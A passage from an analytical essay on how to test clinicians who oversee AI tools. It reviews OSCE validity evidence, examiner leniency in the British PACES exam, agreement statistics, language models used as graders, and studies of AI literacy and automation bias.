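Kane's extrapolation step, from the test to the job, needs evidence from practice. Some comes from Canada, where the medical council introduced a national OSCE as a licensing requirement in 1993. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (2007), Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues followed all 3,424 doctors who took it between 1993 and 1996 and obtained a licence in Ontario or Quebec. They counted complaints to the regulators up to March 2005, which covered the first two to twelve years of each doctor's practice.

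The examination had 20 cases. Doctors spent five or ten minutes with a trained patient while a physician observer completed a checklist. In three or four of the cases the examiners also assessed communication, for instance when a patient with a terminal illness refused treatment. Doctors scored badly if they were condescending or ignored what the patient said.

Patients filed 1,116 complaints, and the regulators retained 696 as valid after investigation. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 retained complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for those in the top quarter. After Tamblyn and colleagues adjusted for sex, specialty, province and country of training, the bottom quarter's rate was 52 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 78 per cent).

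The other OSCE scores, for history taking and examination and for problem solving, had no relationship with complaints, even complaints about the quality of care, where one would most expect a connection. Yet the history and examination score was more reliable than the communication score (0.66 against 0.41), so choosing between them on reliability alone would have meant keeping the one that did not predict complaints.

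A written test also predicted complaints. Before the OSCE, the doctors had answered "key feature" problems, which present a short case and ask only about the critical decisions, where a mistake could affect the patient. A score two standard deviations lower was associated with 51 per cent more retained complaints overall and 77 per cent more about quality of care. The same drop in the OSCE communication score was associated with 38 per cent more complaints overall, and 32 per cent more after adjustment for the written decision-making score, so the OSCE helped predict complaints beyond what the written score could. Tamblyn and colleagues suspect that the written problems predicted complaints because their writers had chosen the points where doctors tend to go wrong, and suggest choosing OSCE content in the same way.

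A licensing body could reasonably use the communication score to offer training, but the score is a poor reason to keep someone out of medicine. The 853 doctors in the bottom quarter had 236 retained complaints between them, so at least 617 (72 per cent) had none during the study. Tamblyn and colleagues wanted a minimum standard for communication, but thought a pass-fail decision would need 10 to 14 cases. That many cases would raise the score's reliability from 0.41 to roughly 0.7, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

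Some of the study's weaknesses make the relationship look smaller than it is, since unreliable scores hide real differences. The effect of others is harder to assess. The researchers had no record of how many patients each doctor saw, and doctors who see more patients have more chances to attract complaints. The council that runs the examination also helped fund the study, and some of the authors worked for the council or the regulators.

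Complaints are a limited measure of competence. Patients can tell when a doctor is rude, but if a radiologist misses a bleed because the tool didn't mark it, the patient may never find out. To repeat the Canadian study with overseers, a hospital would have to look for missed errors itself, for example by having a second radiologist reread a sample of scans.

### What makes a task valid

The Canadian results are a reason not to assume that a task is a valid test just because it closely resembles the job, as taking a history from an actor does. For the scores to mean something, examiners have to first analyze the work and decide which parts of it separate good performance from bad.

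To test how well a radiologist oversees an AI tool, examiners need to find out what the tool gets wrong, how often, and which of its errors hurt patients. In medicine, examiners record decisions about what to test in a blueprint, which ties each station of the exam to a part of the job. A blueprint for this tool might include small bleeds that it tends to miss, bright calcifications that it tends to wrongly highlight, and ordinary scans on which it is right. Without a blueprint, examiners will probably plant whichever errors are easiest to create.

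The station should include the point at which the overseer's choice changes what happens to the patient. If a radiologist spots a bleed that the tool did not mark, but the station ends before she has to report it, the examiner cannot tell whether she would have contradicted the tool. If the examiner begins by saying that the tool has missed something, the station no longer tests whether she would have noticed it herself.

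The candidate should also have the earlier scans and clinical notes she would have on a normal shift, and about as long to read them. Too little time would make the station mostly a test of speed, and extra time would make it a test of what she can do when nobody else is waiting, which may be worth knowing but is a different ability.

Examiners also need a correct response that they can defend. They should agree on it before anyone sits the examination, and decide how to treat answers that are partly right. A radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow and asks for a second scan has neither accepted nor rejected the tool's output, but she may have done what a careful colleague would do. In the key feature problems, responses were graded on their relative quality, which allowed for such cases.

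Finally, the scoring should not reward test-taking tricks. When van der Vleuten's own medical school introduced OSCEs, students began memorising the checklists and performing the items. An overseer could similarly announce at every station that AI can make mistakes and that she has considered automation bias. Examiners can discourage this by giving marks for what she does with the AI's output. They can also add an overall judgement of her performance. Van der Vleuten and colleagues report that overall ratings separated levels of expertise better than detailed checklists did, although examiners disagreed slightly more.

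### Proposals for stations with AI

Three papers from 2026, in dentistry, health policy and radiography, suggest putting AI systems into examinations of health professionals. The stations they describe differ in what a candidate has to notice.

*Preparing the AI-Ready Dentist* (Osathanon, Vacharaksa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a station that shows photographs of the inside of a mouth with possible diagnoses generated by AI. The conditions include lichen planus (an inflammatory disease), leukoplakia (white patches) and early mouth cancer. The student must assess the AI's suggestions, use them to reach a diagnosis and explain the decision. In a second station, the student interprets an AI tool's estimate of tooth decay risk and discusses it with an actor playing the patient.

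The conditions are well chosen, because confusing early cancer with a harmless patch could be disastrous and a biopsy can often provide a defensible answer. But the proposal doesn't specify when the AI should be wrong. If its first suggestion were always correct, a student could pass by reading it aloud. The examiners would need several versions, some with a wrong suggestion at the top of the list. They would also need to know how students do with the same photographs without the AI.

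In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) wants practitioners to find at least two clinically significant falsehoods in a medical note written by AI, and to explain how each could affect the patient's care. The paper suggests an OSCE station as one format. The task resembles real work because doctors increasingly sign notes that an AI system has drafted from a consultation.

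Asking a candidate to find the falsehoods in a consultation note has a few problems as a test. A candidate who knows that there are at least two will keep reading until she has found two, but nobody tells a doctor to do this in everyday practice. She might also mark ten sentences as suspicious, hoping to include the right ones, so the examiners would have to count false alarms. And she would need something to compare the note with, such as a recording of the consultation, to recognise an invented detail.

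The paper's own evidence suggests how artificial the station would be. It cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found unsupported statements in 1.47 per cent of them. The clinicians judged 44 per cent of those statements significant. At that rate, a doctor would have to read about 300 sentences to find two significant falsehoods. The same study found omissions more than twice as often, at 3.45 per cent, and a station about hidden falsehoods would not test whether a doctor notices what the note has left out.

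Hayes (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education*, discusses AI systems that carry out a series of steps, such as choosing scan settings before a radiographer looks at them. Hayes proposes a simulation in which examiners deliberately misconfigure the AI. Learners must detect the anomaly, question the system's output and correct the problem. Hayes also wants OSCEs to assess how candidates document what the AI did and justify overriding it.

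One of the paper's examples from practice would make a good station. A scanner has preset everything for a scan of the lung arteries, and the radiographer notices that the patient has poor kidney function and reduces the dose of contrast dye. The decisive moment is obvious because the dose can't be reduced once the dye is in the patient. The record of her reasons would help with Kane's scoring step, since examiners could use it to distinguish a radiographer who had read the kidney results from one who lowers the dose for everybody. But examiners should not give much weight to "explanatory depth", which Hayes includes as a measure of performance, because some people explain themselves very well after missing the problem.

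All three are proposals, and none reports results from candidates who sat the stations. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou acknowledges that the measurement properties of the suggested competencies are untested. Hayes, who founded and runs a training company, says researchers still need to study directly whether simulation training reduces uncritical acceptance of AI.

Examiners have gone further with using AI to write ordinary OSCE stations. *Ten tips for utilizing AI to generate high quality OSCE stations* (Zafar, Aboueisha and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience with national specialty examinations in the United Arab Emirates, and cites a randomised trial in which students performed about as well after practising on AI-written stations as on stations written by teachers. Using AI this way could make the long examinations that case specificity requires cheaper to produce, though it doesn't test a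 candidate's oversight of AI. Staff in the Emirates needed extra time to deal with inconsistencies in the AI's output, so examiners may be the first people to need good oversight skills.

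## Examiner ratings in the British physicians' examination

A candidate's mark in a clinical examination depends partly on the examiner. British doctors call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) measured how much this difference affects marks in the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES), which doctors take to become members of the UK Royal Colleges of Physicians.

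In the format studied, candidates went round five 20-minute stations and did seven tasks, such as examining a patient's heart or handling a difficult ethical conversation. Two examiners watched each task and, without conferring, marked it as a clear fail (1), fail (2), pass (3) or clear pass (4). There was no borderline mark. Each candidate therefore received 14 marks from ten examiners and needed a total of 41 out of 56 to pass. Unlike in a standard objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates at the same station could see different patients, so examiners had to allow for how difficult each patient was.

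The data covered nine sittings between June 2001 and March 2004, with 10,145 candidates (anyone who resat counted again), 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks.

### Separating strictness from ability

An examiner's average mark is a poor guide to how strict they are, because they may have met weak candidates or worked mostly at a hard station. PACES avoids this problem by having two examiners watch the same performance. If Dr Adams keeps giving lower marks than Dr Brown for the same performances, Adams is stricter. If Brown later examines with Dr Clark, researchers can also compare Adams with Clark, even if the two have never met. Enough examiners moved between centres to link all 1,259 in this way, but only when several sittings were combined. When McManus and colleagues analysed only two consecutive sittings, the examiners fell into 19 unlinked groups.

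They then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, named after the statistician Georg Rasch. It assigns an ability to every candidate, a difficulty to every station, a strictness to every examiner and a height to each step up the marking scale. For the step from fail to pass:

*log-odds of a pass = ability − station difficulty − examiner strictness − height of the step*

The odds are the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A computer finds the values that best fit all the marks at once, so an examiner does not appear strict just because they met weak candidates.

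Examiners' strictness had a standard deviation of 0.33 on the log-odds scale. If an average examiner were equally likely to pass or fail a candidate (log-odds of zero), an examiner one standard deviation stricter would have a 42 per cent chance of passing that candidate, and one standard deviation more lenient a 58 per cent chance (ignoring clear passes and clear fails).

### How many results would change

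Candidates accounted for 87 per cent of the systematic variance in marks, examiners for 12 per cent and stations for 1 per cent. These percentages exclude any variance the model could not explain. The model has no term for a candidate who is good at examining the heart but poor at examining the nervous system, or for an examiner who dislikes a particular candidate.

Examiners' strictness followed a roughly normal distribution, so most were neither especially strict nor especially lenient. Strictness was also fairly stable. Among examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, strictness in earlier sittings correlated at 0.60 with strictness in later ones.

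McManus and colleagues recalculated every result as if all candidates had met equally strict examiners. On the corrected marks, 263 candidates who had failed (2.6 per cent) would have passed, 156 who had passed (1.5 per cent) would have failed, and the other 95.9 per cent would have had the same result. The follow-up study *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* points out that the effect was small partly because each candidate met ten examiners, which diluted the influence of any one strict or lenient examiner. Ordinary imprecision in the marks was a bigger problem than differences in strictness. A candidate who scored 41 could plausibly have had a true score from 35 to 47, and most of that uncertainty would remain after correcting for strictness.

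Examiner strictness has affected scores much more in other examinations. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites an OSCE on communication skills in which examiner strictness explained 44 per cent of the variation in scores and student ability only 10.3 per cent. If a hospital used only two or three examiners to test its radiologists, one examiner's strictness could affect a radiologist's result more than it would in PACES, where more examiners mark each candidate.

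### Why examiners can agree and still be unreliable

The simplest measure of whether examiners agree is percentage agreement, the share of performances to which two examiners give the same mark. It can mislead when nearly everyone passes. Suppose two examiners each mark the same 100 radiologists at a station with a false highlight:

| | Examiner B passes | Examiner B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A passes | 91 | 4 |
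| Examiner A fails | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 radiologists out of 100, which sounds excellent. But each examiner passes 95 per cent of the candidates. If both had handed out passes at random at that rate, they would still have agreed 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement on chance the examiners achieved:

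*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nine radiologists failed with at least one examiner, but only one failed with both. If the hospital bars anyone who fails, who is barred will depend largely on which examiner they get. Kappa also depends on the mix of candidates, so the same two examiners might well have a higher kappa with a group in which half the performances were poor.

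For numerical scores, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between candidates. The rest comes from examiners' inconsistency and differences in their strictness. One version of the ICC ignores constant differences in strictness, which is reasonable if a hospital only wants to rank people. Two examiners can give very similar marks and still have a low ICC if the candidates differ from each other even less than the examiners' marks do.

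In a Japanese study, *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues, 2026), two educators independently marked 40 transcripts of junior doctors interviewing simulated patients, on a six-point scale. Their marks for history taking were within one point of each other 80 per cent of the time, but the ICC was only 0.13. Most of the doctors scored around five, and one educator's marks were more than a point higher overall, so the differences between educators obscured the differences between doctors.

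Examiners can agree far more closely than this. At two student competitions in China, pairs of trained experts reached ICCs of 0.97 to 0.99 (Wang and Wang, 2026, *Can artificial intelligence outperform experts in assessing clinical skills?*). Written answers also seem easier to mark consistently. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.87 between human graders.

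Internal consistency measures how closely the items on a mark sheet rise and fall together, and is easily mistaken for agreement between examiners. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports an internal consistency of 0.96 for an 18-item mark sheet derived from PACES. But only one psychiatrist marked each transcript, so it is not known whether another would have given the same marks. A figure that high could even reflect a bias that *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* describes as the halo effect, in which an examiner's general impression of a student influences the marks for everything else.

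### More stations or more examiners

Generalizability theory splits the variation in marks into its sources, then predicts how reliable the average mark would be under different designs. Imagine that a hospital has piloted an examination for overseers and found these variances for a single mark:

- **Candidates:** 0.20, from real differences in ability.
- **Examiner strictness:** 0.05.
- **Candidate by station:** 0.35, because people do well on some cases and badly on others (case specificity).
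- **Residual:** 0.40, which covers everything else, including an examiner's reaction to a particular candidate.

These add up to 1, so the dependability of a single mark, which is the theory's counterpart of reliability, is 0.20. Averaging works as in the Spearman-Brown formula, except that each source of error shrinks according to how many times the examination samples it. With ten stations and a different examiner at each, all three are divided by ten (assuming the stations are equally difficult):

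*0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05/10 + 0.35/10 + 0.40/10) = 0.20 / 0.28 = 0.714*

With five stations and two examiners at each, the hospital still pays for ten marks from ten examiners, but each candidate meets only five cases:

*0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05/10 + 0.35/5 + 0.40/10) = 0.20 / 0.315 = 0.635*

A second examiner at a station watches the same case as the first, so adding one does not reduce the effect of a candidate's bad luck in getting that case. Doubling the number of marks to twenty would give a dependability of 0.83 with twenty stations and one examiner at each, but only 0.78 with ten stations and two at each. Having one person mark all ten stations would be the worst choice, since dependability could then not exceed 0.62.

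The numbers are invented, and a real examination could have a different pattern. In *Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination*, students managing the same type of complaint got different scenarios, and the scenario affected grades much less than the examiner did. A hospital would have to run the pilot before deciding where to spend its money.

McManus and colleagues still defend using two examiners. They suspect that examiners take more care when a colleague is marking the same performance, and they could not have measured examiners' strictness in PACES without the pairs. An overseer examination might get most of both benefits by having one examiner mark each station on the day and a second mark a sample of recordings later. The work happens largely on a screen, so it is easy to record.

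### Training, checklists and correction

Examiner training is the usual remedy for inconsistent marking, but the evidence for it is weak. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, found only 20 studies, with inconsistent results. In a 1980 study, examiners marked videos of students, some of the examiners received up to two and a half hours of training, and all of them marked the same videos again two months later. The training did not significantly improve agreement. Other studies that found a benefit tended to find it for borderline performances, which would be useful because differences in marking can decide whether those students pass.

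More intensive training can improve examiners' accuracy. *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (Edwards, Yeates and colleagues, 2025) cites a programme that raised it to 58.1 per cent, compared with 49.7 per cent. The programme took six hours, plus three further modules over three months. In their own study, Edwards and colleagues showed 16 examiners a video of a student along with an expert panel's score. Examiners who disagreed with the panel sometimes changed their minds and sometimes dismissed the panel. There was some basis for dismissing it, because the panel's own first scores for the borderline student had ranged from 14 to 17 out of 27, at a station where the pass mark was 16.

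Studies disagree on whether examiners score more reliably with checklists, which should in theory leave less room for opinion, or with global ratings, which are single overall judgements of a performance. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared three ways of scoring the same emergency skills and found the checklist the least reliable. Checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with examiners' global ratings. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians doing heart ultrasound, the checklist was more reliable than the global rating, possibly because its items used a five-point scale instead of the usual yes or no. Global ratings are quicker, so an examination that uses them can include more cases.

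A checklist works well for recording an overseer's visible actions, such as whether she opened the earlier scan or overrode the tool before the report went out. But *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that checklists often fail to show whether poor performance came from a gap in knowledge, skill or reasoning.

Statistically correcting marks for examiner strictness requires more data than most hospitals will have. Even after an examiner had seen 50 PACES candidates, the standard error of their estimated strictness was about 0.19, more than half the standard deviation between examiners. McManus and colleagues would rather strict examiners ("hawks") did not try to become more lenient, because a constant bias is easier to correct than a changing one. They suggest pairing hawks with lenient examiners ("doves") so that the raw marks can be used without correction.

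In the worked example, removing strictness completely from a ten-station examination would raise dependability from 0.714 to 0.727. Adding an eleventh station would raise it to 0.733.

Correcting for strictness also cannot help when examiners disagree about which candidates are better. In *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders* (Huang, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), three surgeons and six language models marked answers to surgical cases, and this disagreement was the largest source of variation. The candidates were also language models and the surgeons had no calibration training, so the result may not apply to an ordinary examination.

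### Language models as examiners

A language model can mark thousands of transcripts, and its marks can be very consistent. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 122 students' case summaries five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical marks every time (ICC of at least 0.99), but even with the best-performing prompts it matched the human experts' marks only 71 per cent of the time.

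Models agree best with human raters when they only have to judge whether something happened. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026), two models and a physician marked 12 student interviews. The models' kappa with the physician was 0.89 on whether the student obtained particular facts from the patient, but 0.62 to 0.64 on how the student presented the diagnosis and plan. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 92 students, with an ICC of 0.54 for gathering information and 0.29 for communication. DeepSeek-V3, the model in that study, also scored weaker students relatively generously, which is a serious fault in an examination meant to identify them.

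Interpreting documents may cause further difficulty. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.41 between GPT-4o-mini and human examiners across 14 stations, but 0.85 at stations where students only talked to a patient and had no documents to analyse. An oversight station always includes the AI's output to analyse.

Human marks are an imperfect standard for judging the models. Hirosawa and colleagues found ICCs of only 0.04 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.22 for Gemini 3.0 Pro against the marks two educators agreed on. But the ICC between the educators was only 0.14 before they discussed the transcripts, so even a perfect examiner might have disagreed with their agreed marks. Companies have since released stronger models than any in these studies, and the newer models may do better.

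Thind, Javidi and Schwartz (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula* that medical schools mostly use AI in clinical skills teaching to supplement practice and feedback. For graded examinations, Kubota, Nishimura and colleagues (2026) propose in *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* that a model should suggest marks, linking each to a moment in the recording, and that a human examiner should accept, edit or reject each suggested mark. They warn that too much automation could weaken examiners' judgement. Examiners working this way would be overseeing an AI system, and a medical school could test how well they do it by planting wrong marks among the suggestions.

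### Marking an overseer

PACES examiners can watch a doctor feel a patient's abdomen and then hear what the doctor concluded. A radiologist overseeing an AI system does much of that work by looking silently at a screen. Her examiner can see that she rejected an area the AI highlighted, but not whether she recognised a calcified blood vessel or simply rejects anything faint. The examiner can ask for her reasons after she has filed the report, but people can easily come up with reasons afterwards. A log of what she opened is a useful check on her answers. If she says she compared the scan with last year's, the log records whether she opened the earlier one.

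Examiners are also prone to automation bias. If the tool leaves a bleed unmarked, an examiner relying on the same screen may miss it too and give full marks to a radiologist who passed the scan as clear. A second examiner could easily make the same mistake. The two would then agree perfectly, and neither kappa nor the Rasch model would reveal the error, because both methods only compare examiners with one another. The safest precaution is for the examiners to read every scan without the tool when they draw up the answer key.

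Knowing the answer can also make an examiner too harsh or too generous. A bleed looks obvious once someone has pointed it out, so the examiner may think a radiologist careless for missing something that most of her colleagues would miss. Or the examiner may take a vague remark about one corner of the scan as proof that she saw the bleed. Unaided baselines help with the harshness by showing how hard each scan is. Before opening the answer key, the examiner could write down what the radiologist checked and concluded, to limit the generosity. Blinded marking, which researchers used in the experiment on physicians trained in AI literacy, can hide who the candidate is, but it does not solve either problem if the examiner has the key.

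### Whether planted errors make examiners unnecessary

If a hospital plants the errors itself, it doesn't need examiners to count how many a radiologist catches or how many correct outputs she wrongly overrides, provided that experts have agreed on the answer key. The software records what she does with each output and a computer can check it against the key, so these two counts don't depend on how strict an examiner is.

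The reply is partly right even about reasoning. A radiologist who rejects every faint highlight will be wrong when one of them marks a real bleed. With enough well-chosen cases, examiners will be able to detect a crude rule like this from her answers, without asking her about it. But they will detect only the rules they thought of when they chose the cases.

Counting the errors a radiologist catches is easier than scoring what she does next. Suppose three radiologists notice a bleed that an AI tool missed and add it to their reports. One phones the ward immediately, because the patient is about to receive a blood thinner. Another leaves the report for the morning team. The third phones, but also tells the ward that the tool is broken, and the staff start ignoring its correct findings about other patients. All three would get full marks if the answer key only recorded whether they caught the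 error. Software could record the time of each call, but someone with clinical knowledge has to judge how urgent the call was and whether the explanation was accurate.

A hospital could score many short cases with the key and use examiners only for a few longer ones. With the variances in the worked example, five such stations with one examiner each would have a dependability of 0.56, below the usual minimum of 0.80.

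## A knowledge quiz against work tasks in a US Navy course

A multiple-choice quiz needs no examiners, and an hour of multiple choice was more reliable than an hour of practical stations in van der Vleuten and Schuwirth's comparison. A hospital that could identify competent overseers with a quiz on AI would have little reason to pay for a more elaborate test. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) compared such quizzes with practical work in a robotics course for the US Navy.

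Carnegie Mellon University ran the course for people who would operate and maintain robots. Their jobs would involve AI systems, such as software that recognises objects in a robot's camera images, but they would not have to design any. The six-week course included six modules on using AI, which covered what AI systems can do, how data quality affects them, and how to notice and troubleshoot failures. Thirteen trainees took it in the summer of 2024 and another thirteen in early 2025.

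### The three quizzes

The first group sat an established AI literacy test that Hornberger and colleagues developed for university students. A person could operate a robot without knowing the answer to one item, "Which of the following interdisciplinary research fields is also a subfield of AI?" The correct answer is natural language processing, and the wrong options include blockchain and bioinformatics.

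Before the second group arrived, Bogart and colleagues dropped 17 of the 30 questions and wrote 13 new ones. Some old questions were out of date. Two were based on the assumptions that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems and that a person could identify a chatbot by making ironic remarks. AI systems had since become good at proving theorems and handling irony, so a trainee who kept up with AI could lose marks for knowing this. Other questions were matters of opinion, and the test had no questions about generative AI.

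The revised test also had problems, and Bogart and colleagues later excluded three more questions. One was about the worst problem with "black box" AI, meaning systems whose reasoning people cannot inspect. Trainees did worse on this question after the course than before it. Their most common wrong answer was that people may trust such a system's decisions without questioning them, which is a fairly good answer for someone who will oversee AI.

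The third quiz was part of a competition at the end of the second course. Its questions describe situations from naval work, such as navigation, aircraft maintenance and base security. In one, an AI model predicts landing gear failures, and the candidate is checking its predictions against engineers' reports, many of which contain only vague entries such as "mechanical issue". The question is "How does this affect the AI model?" and the correct answer is that the model may struggle to learn because its training labels are inconsistent. The candidate must apply knowledge to a case, which puts the quiz at the "knows how" level of Miller's pyramid. AI experts reviewed the scenarios, but naval experts did not.

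### The practical tasks

The competition also included three tasks without multiple-choice answers. In one, competitors took photographs with a phone to build a dataset for ground robots that would detect intruders, then organised the images and described each one in a spreadsheet. In another, they explained in their own words how they had done this and what difficulties they had met.

In the third task, they sent a robot around an enclosed space to photograph objects such as footballs. They labelled the images and used them to train a model to recognise the objects. Bogart and colleagues scored each model by its F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's reports that are correct) with recall (the share of the objects that it finds):

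*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

A model that reported a football everywhere would have perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 would be low. The same formula could score an overseer, with her catch rate as recall and the share of her rejections that were justified as precision.

### What improved and what predicted performance

Trainees took a short quiz before and after each module, and their scores rose. A gain as large as the second group's would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 (p = 0.0002). Scores on the literacy tests did not improve significantly in either group (p = 0.165 for the established test and 0.28 for the revised one).

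Bogart and colleagues suspect that the literacy tests do not measure what the course taught. The second group did significantly worse on the data questions after the course than before, even though the trainees had practised working with datasets. Those questions concerned details of handling data for AI training, and the course had not emphasised the terminology.

However, the module quizzes were also more likely to show a gain, because each used the same questions before and after, so trainees could remember them and listen for the answers. And 13 people are too few to rule out a real gain in literacy. A before-and-after study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain only if the average gain is at least about 0.85 of the standard deviation of individual gains. The first group's result is even less certain, because Bogart and colleagues give the number of trainees who took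 the final test as three in their text and 12 in a table.

The main evidence for the scenario quiz comes from correlations in the second group:

| | Revised literacy test | Module quizzes | Scenario quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario quiz | 0.74 | 0.80 | – |
| Open-ended explanations | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Collecting a dataset | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Training an image model | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

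The scenario quiz predicted performance on two of the three tasks better than the revised literacy test did, and on the third worse. Bogart and colleagues propose the quiz as a new kind of AI literacy test.

Only ten people had all the measures, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.61 runs from about −0.03 to 0.90, and the gap between 0.61 and 0.43 could easily be due to chance. The gap for the open-ended explanations, 0.70 against 0.24, is harder to attribute to chance, since a standard test for comparing two correlations in the same group gives a p-value of about 0.02. However, Bogart and colleagues write that the literacy test predicted the open-ended answers better, which is the opposite of what their table shows. Their description would fit the dataset task, so they may have mixed up the two.

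The scenario quiz also resembles the older tests. It is multiple choice, and its correlations of 0.74 with the literacy test and 0.80 with the module quizzes suggest that it may largely measure how much of the course each trainee absorbed. The trainees took it only once, after the course, so nobody knows whether training raises scores on it. Bogart and colleagues proposed it as a literacy test after finding that it correlated with the other tasks, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

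Another difficulty for a hospital using these results is that the practical tasks were about building an AI system. Nobody in the competition had to decide whether to reject a finished system's output. Someone may be very good at labelling footballs and still accept a false highlight on a scan. Bogart and colleagues make a sensible case for tests that resemble the work, but these tasks don't resemble an overseer's work.

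### Self-ratings and tested knowledge

Many measures of AI literacy ask people to rate themselves and contain no test. An earlier review, cited in *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), found 16 scales, 13 of which used self-ratings. Verí pooled three studies in which the same people rated their AI literacy and took a knowledge test. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.055 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156).

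That is almost no relationship. If both scores were normally distributed, a person in the top half for self-rating would have about a 52 per cent chance of being in the top half for knowledge. Even at the upper end of the interval, the chance would be 55 per cent.

The estimate rests on three studies from one research programme, all of which used German-speaking adults and versions of the same questionnaire. The largest study carries 77 per cent of the weight, and its reported correlation and p-value are inconsistent with its sample of 2,131 people. Without it, the pooled correlation is 0.107, with an interval so wide that it excludes almost no values. Verí concludes only that there is no basis for treating self-ratings as a substitute for test scores, which seems right.

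One of the three studies, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025), introduced the AICOS, a test of 51 multiple-choice questions. They cover understanding, applying, creating and detecting AI, as well as AI ethics and generative AI. Some of the questions come from the Hornberger test that the first Navy group took. Among 514 adults, the AICOS had an internal consistency of 0.83, and people with a computer science background scored higher than others.

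Markus and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 between AICOS scores and a follow-up test as evidence that the AICOS can predict performance. The follow-up was five more multiple-choice questions, mostly about IT, answered in the same session, so the result shows that people who do well on one quiz tend to do well on another. They acknowledge that the AICOS measures only knowledge, which is often weakly related to behaviour, and call for behavioural measures.

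*GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a work task with a test of 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI, which had an internal consistency of 0.80 among 355 students. In one question, an AI tool has summarised a research paper on screen time and children's attention, and the candidate chooses what to do next. The best answer is to check the summary against the original paper, and 72 per cent of students in an earlier trial chose it. Fewer of them would probably check the paper if they were busy.

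Jin and colleagues tested whether GLAT scores predict performance outside the quiz by giving 83 students from health fields complicated charts about nurses' teamwork in a simulated ward. The students interpreted one set of charts alone, then a second set with help from a chatbot. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the GLAT did about 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot, after controlling for unaided performance, chart-reading skill and self-rated ability with ChatGPT (p = 0.04). Self-rated ability did not significantly predict performance with the chatbot, and its estimated effect was slightly negative.

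This is better evidence for a knowledge quiz than anything in the Navy study. But it is still one small study with a p-value not far below the usual threshold, and chart-reading skill mattered more than the GLAT score (0.32 versus 0.22). Jin and colleagues also designed the chatbot to make few errors and planted none. A student could therefore do well by asking good questions and accepting the answers unchecked, which an overseer should not do.

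Self-ratings may be more useful when they ask about habits. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) developed a 13-item questionnaire on whether people verify an AI system's output, want to understand how the system works and reflect on the consequences of relying on it. They tested it in six studies with 1,341 people. In the last study, participants used a chatbot in a fact-checking task, and those with higher scores verified claims in more ways and judged more accurately which claims were true.

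People's reports of their own checking are therefore somewhat related to what they do. But these participants had no reason to pretend. A radiologist whose job depends on the questionnaire can easily work out which answers the hospital wants, and Lau and colleagues did not design it for employment decisions.

### Knowledge of AI and wrong advice

An examiner might also ask whether people who know more about AI are better at resisting its mistakes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines how knowledge of AI relates to reliance on it among about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

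According to Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least knowledge of AI changed their answer 22 per cent of the time after receiving the AI's advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with some knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject become overconfident. If they are right, a short AI course could make some people worse at overseeing AI.

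There are two reasons to doubt that the study shows this. The percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a person who changes less often may be resisting bad advice or ignoring good advice. The study also measured knowledge with a two-question quiz, on which only 25 of the 9,000 people got full marks. The 16 per cent figure at the top of the scale therefore depends on very few people and on the curve that Horowitz and Kahn chose to fit.

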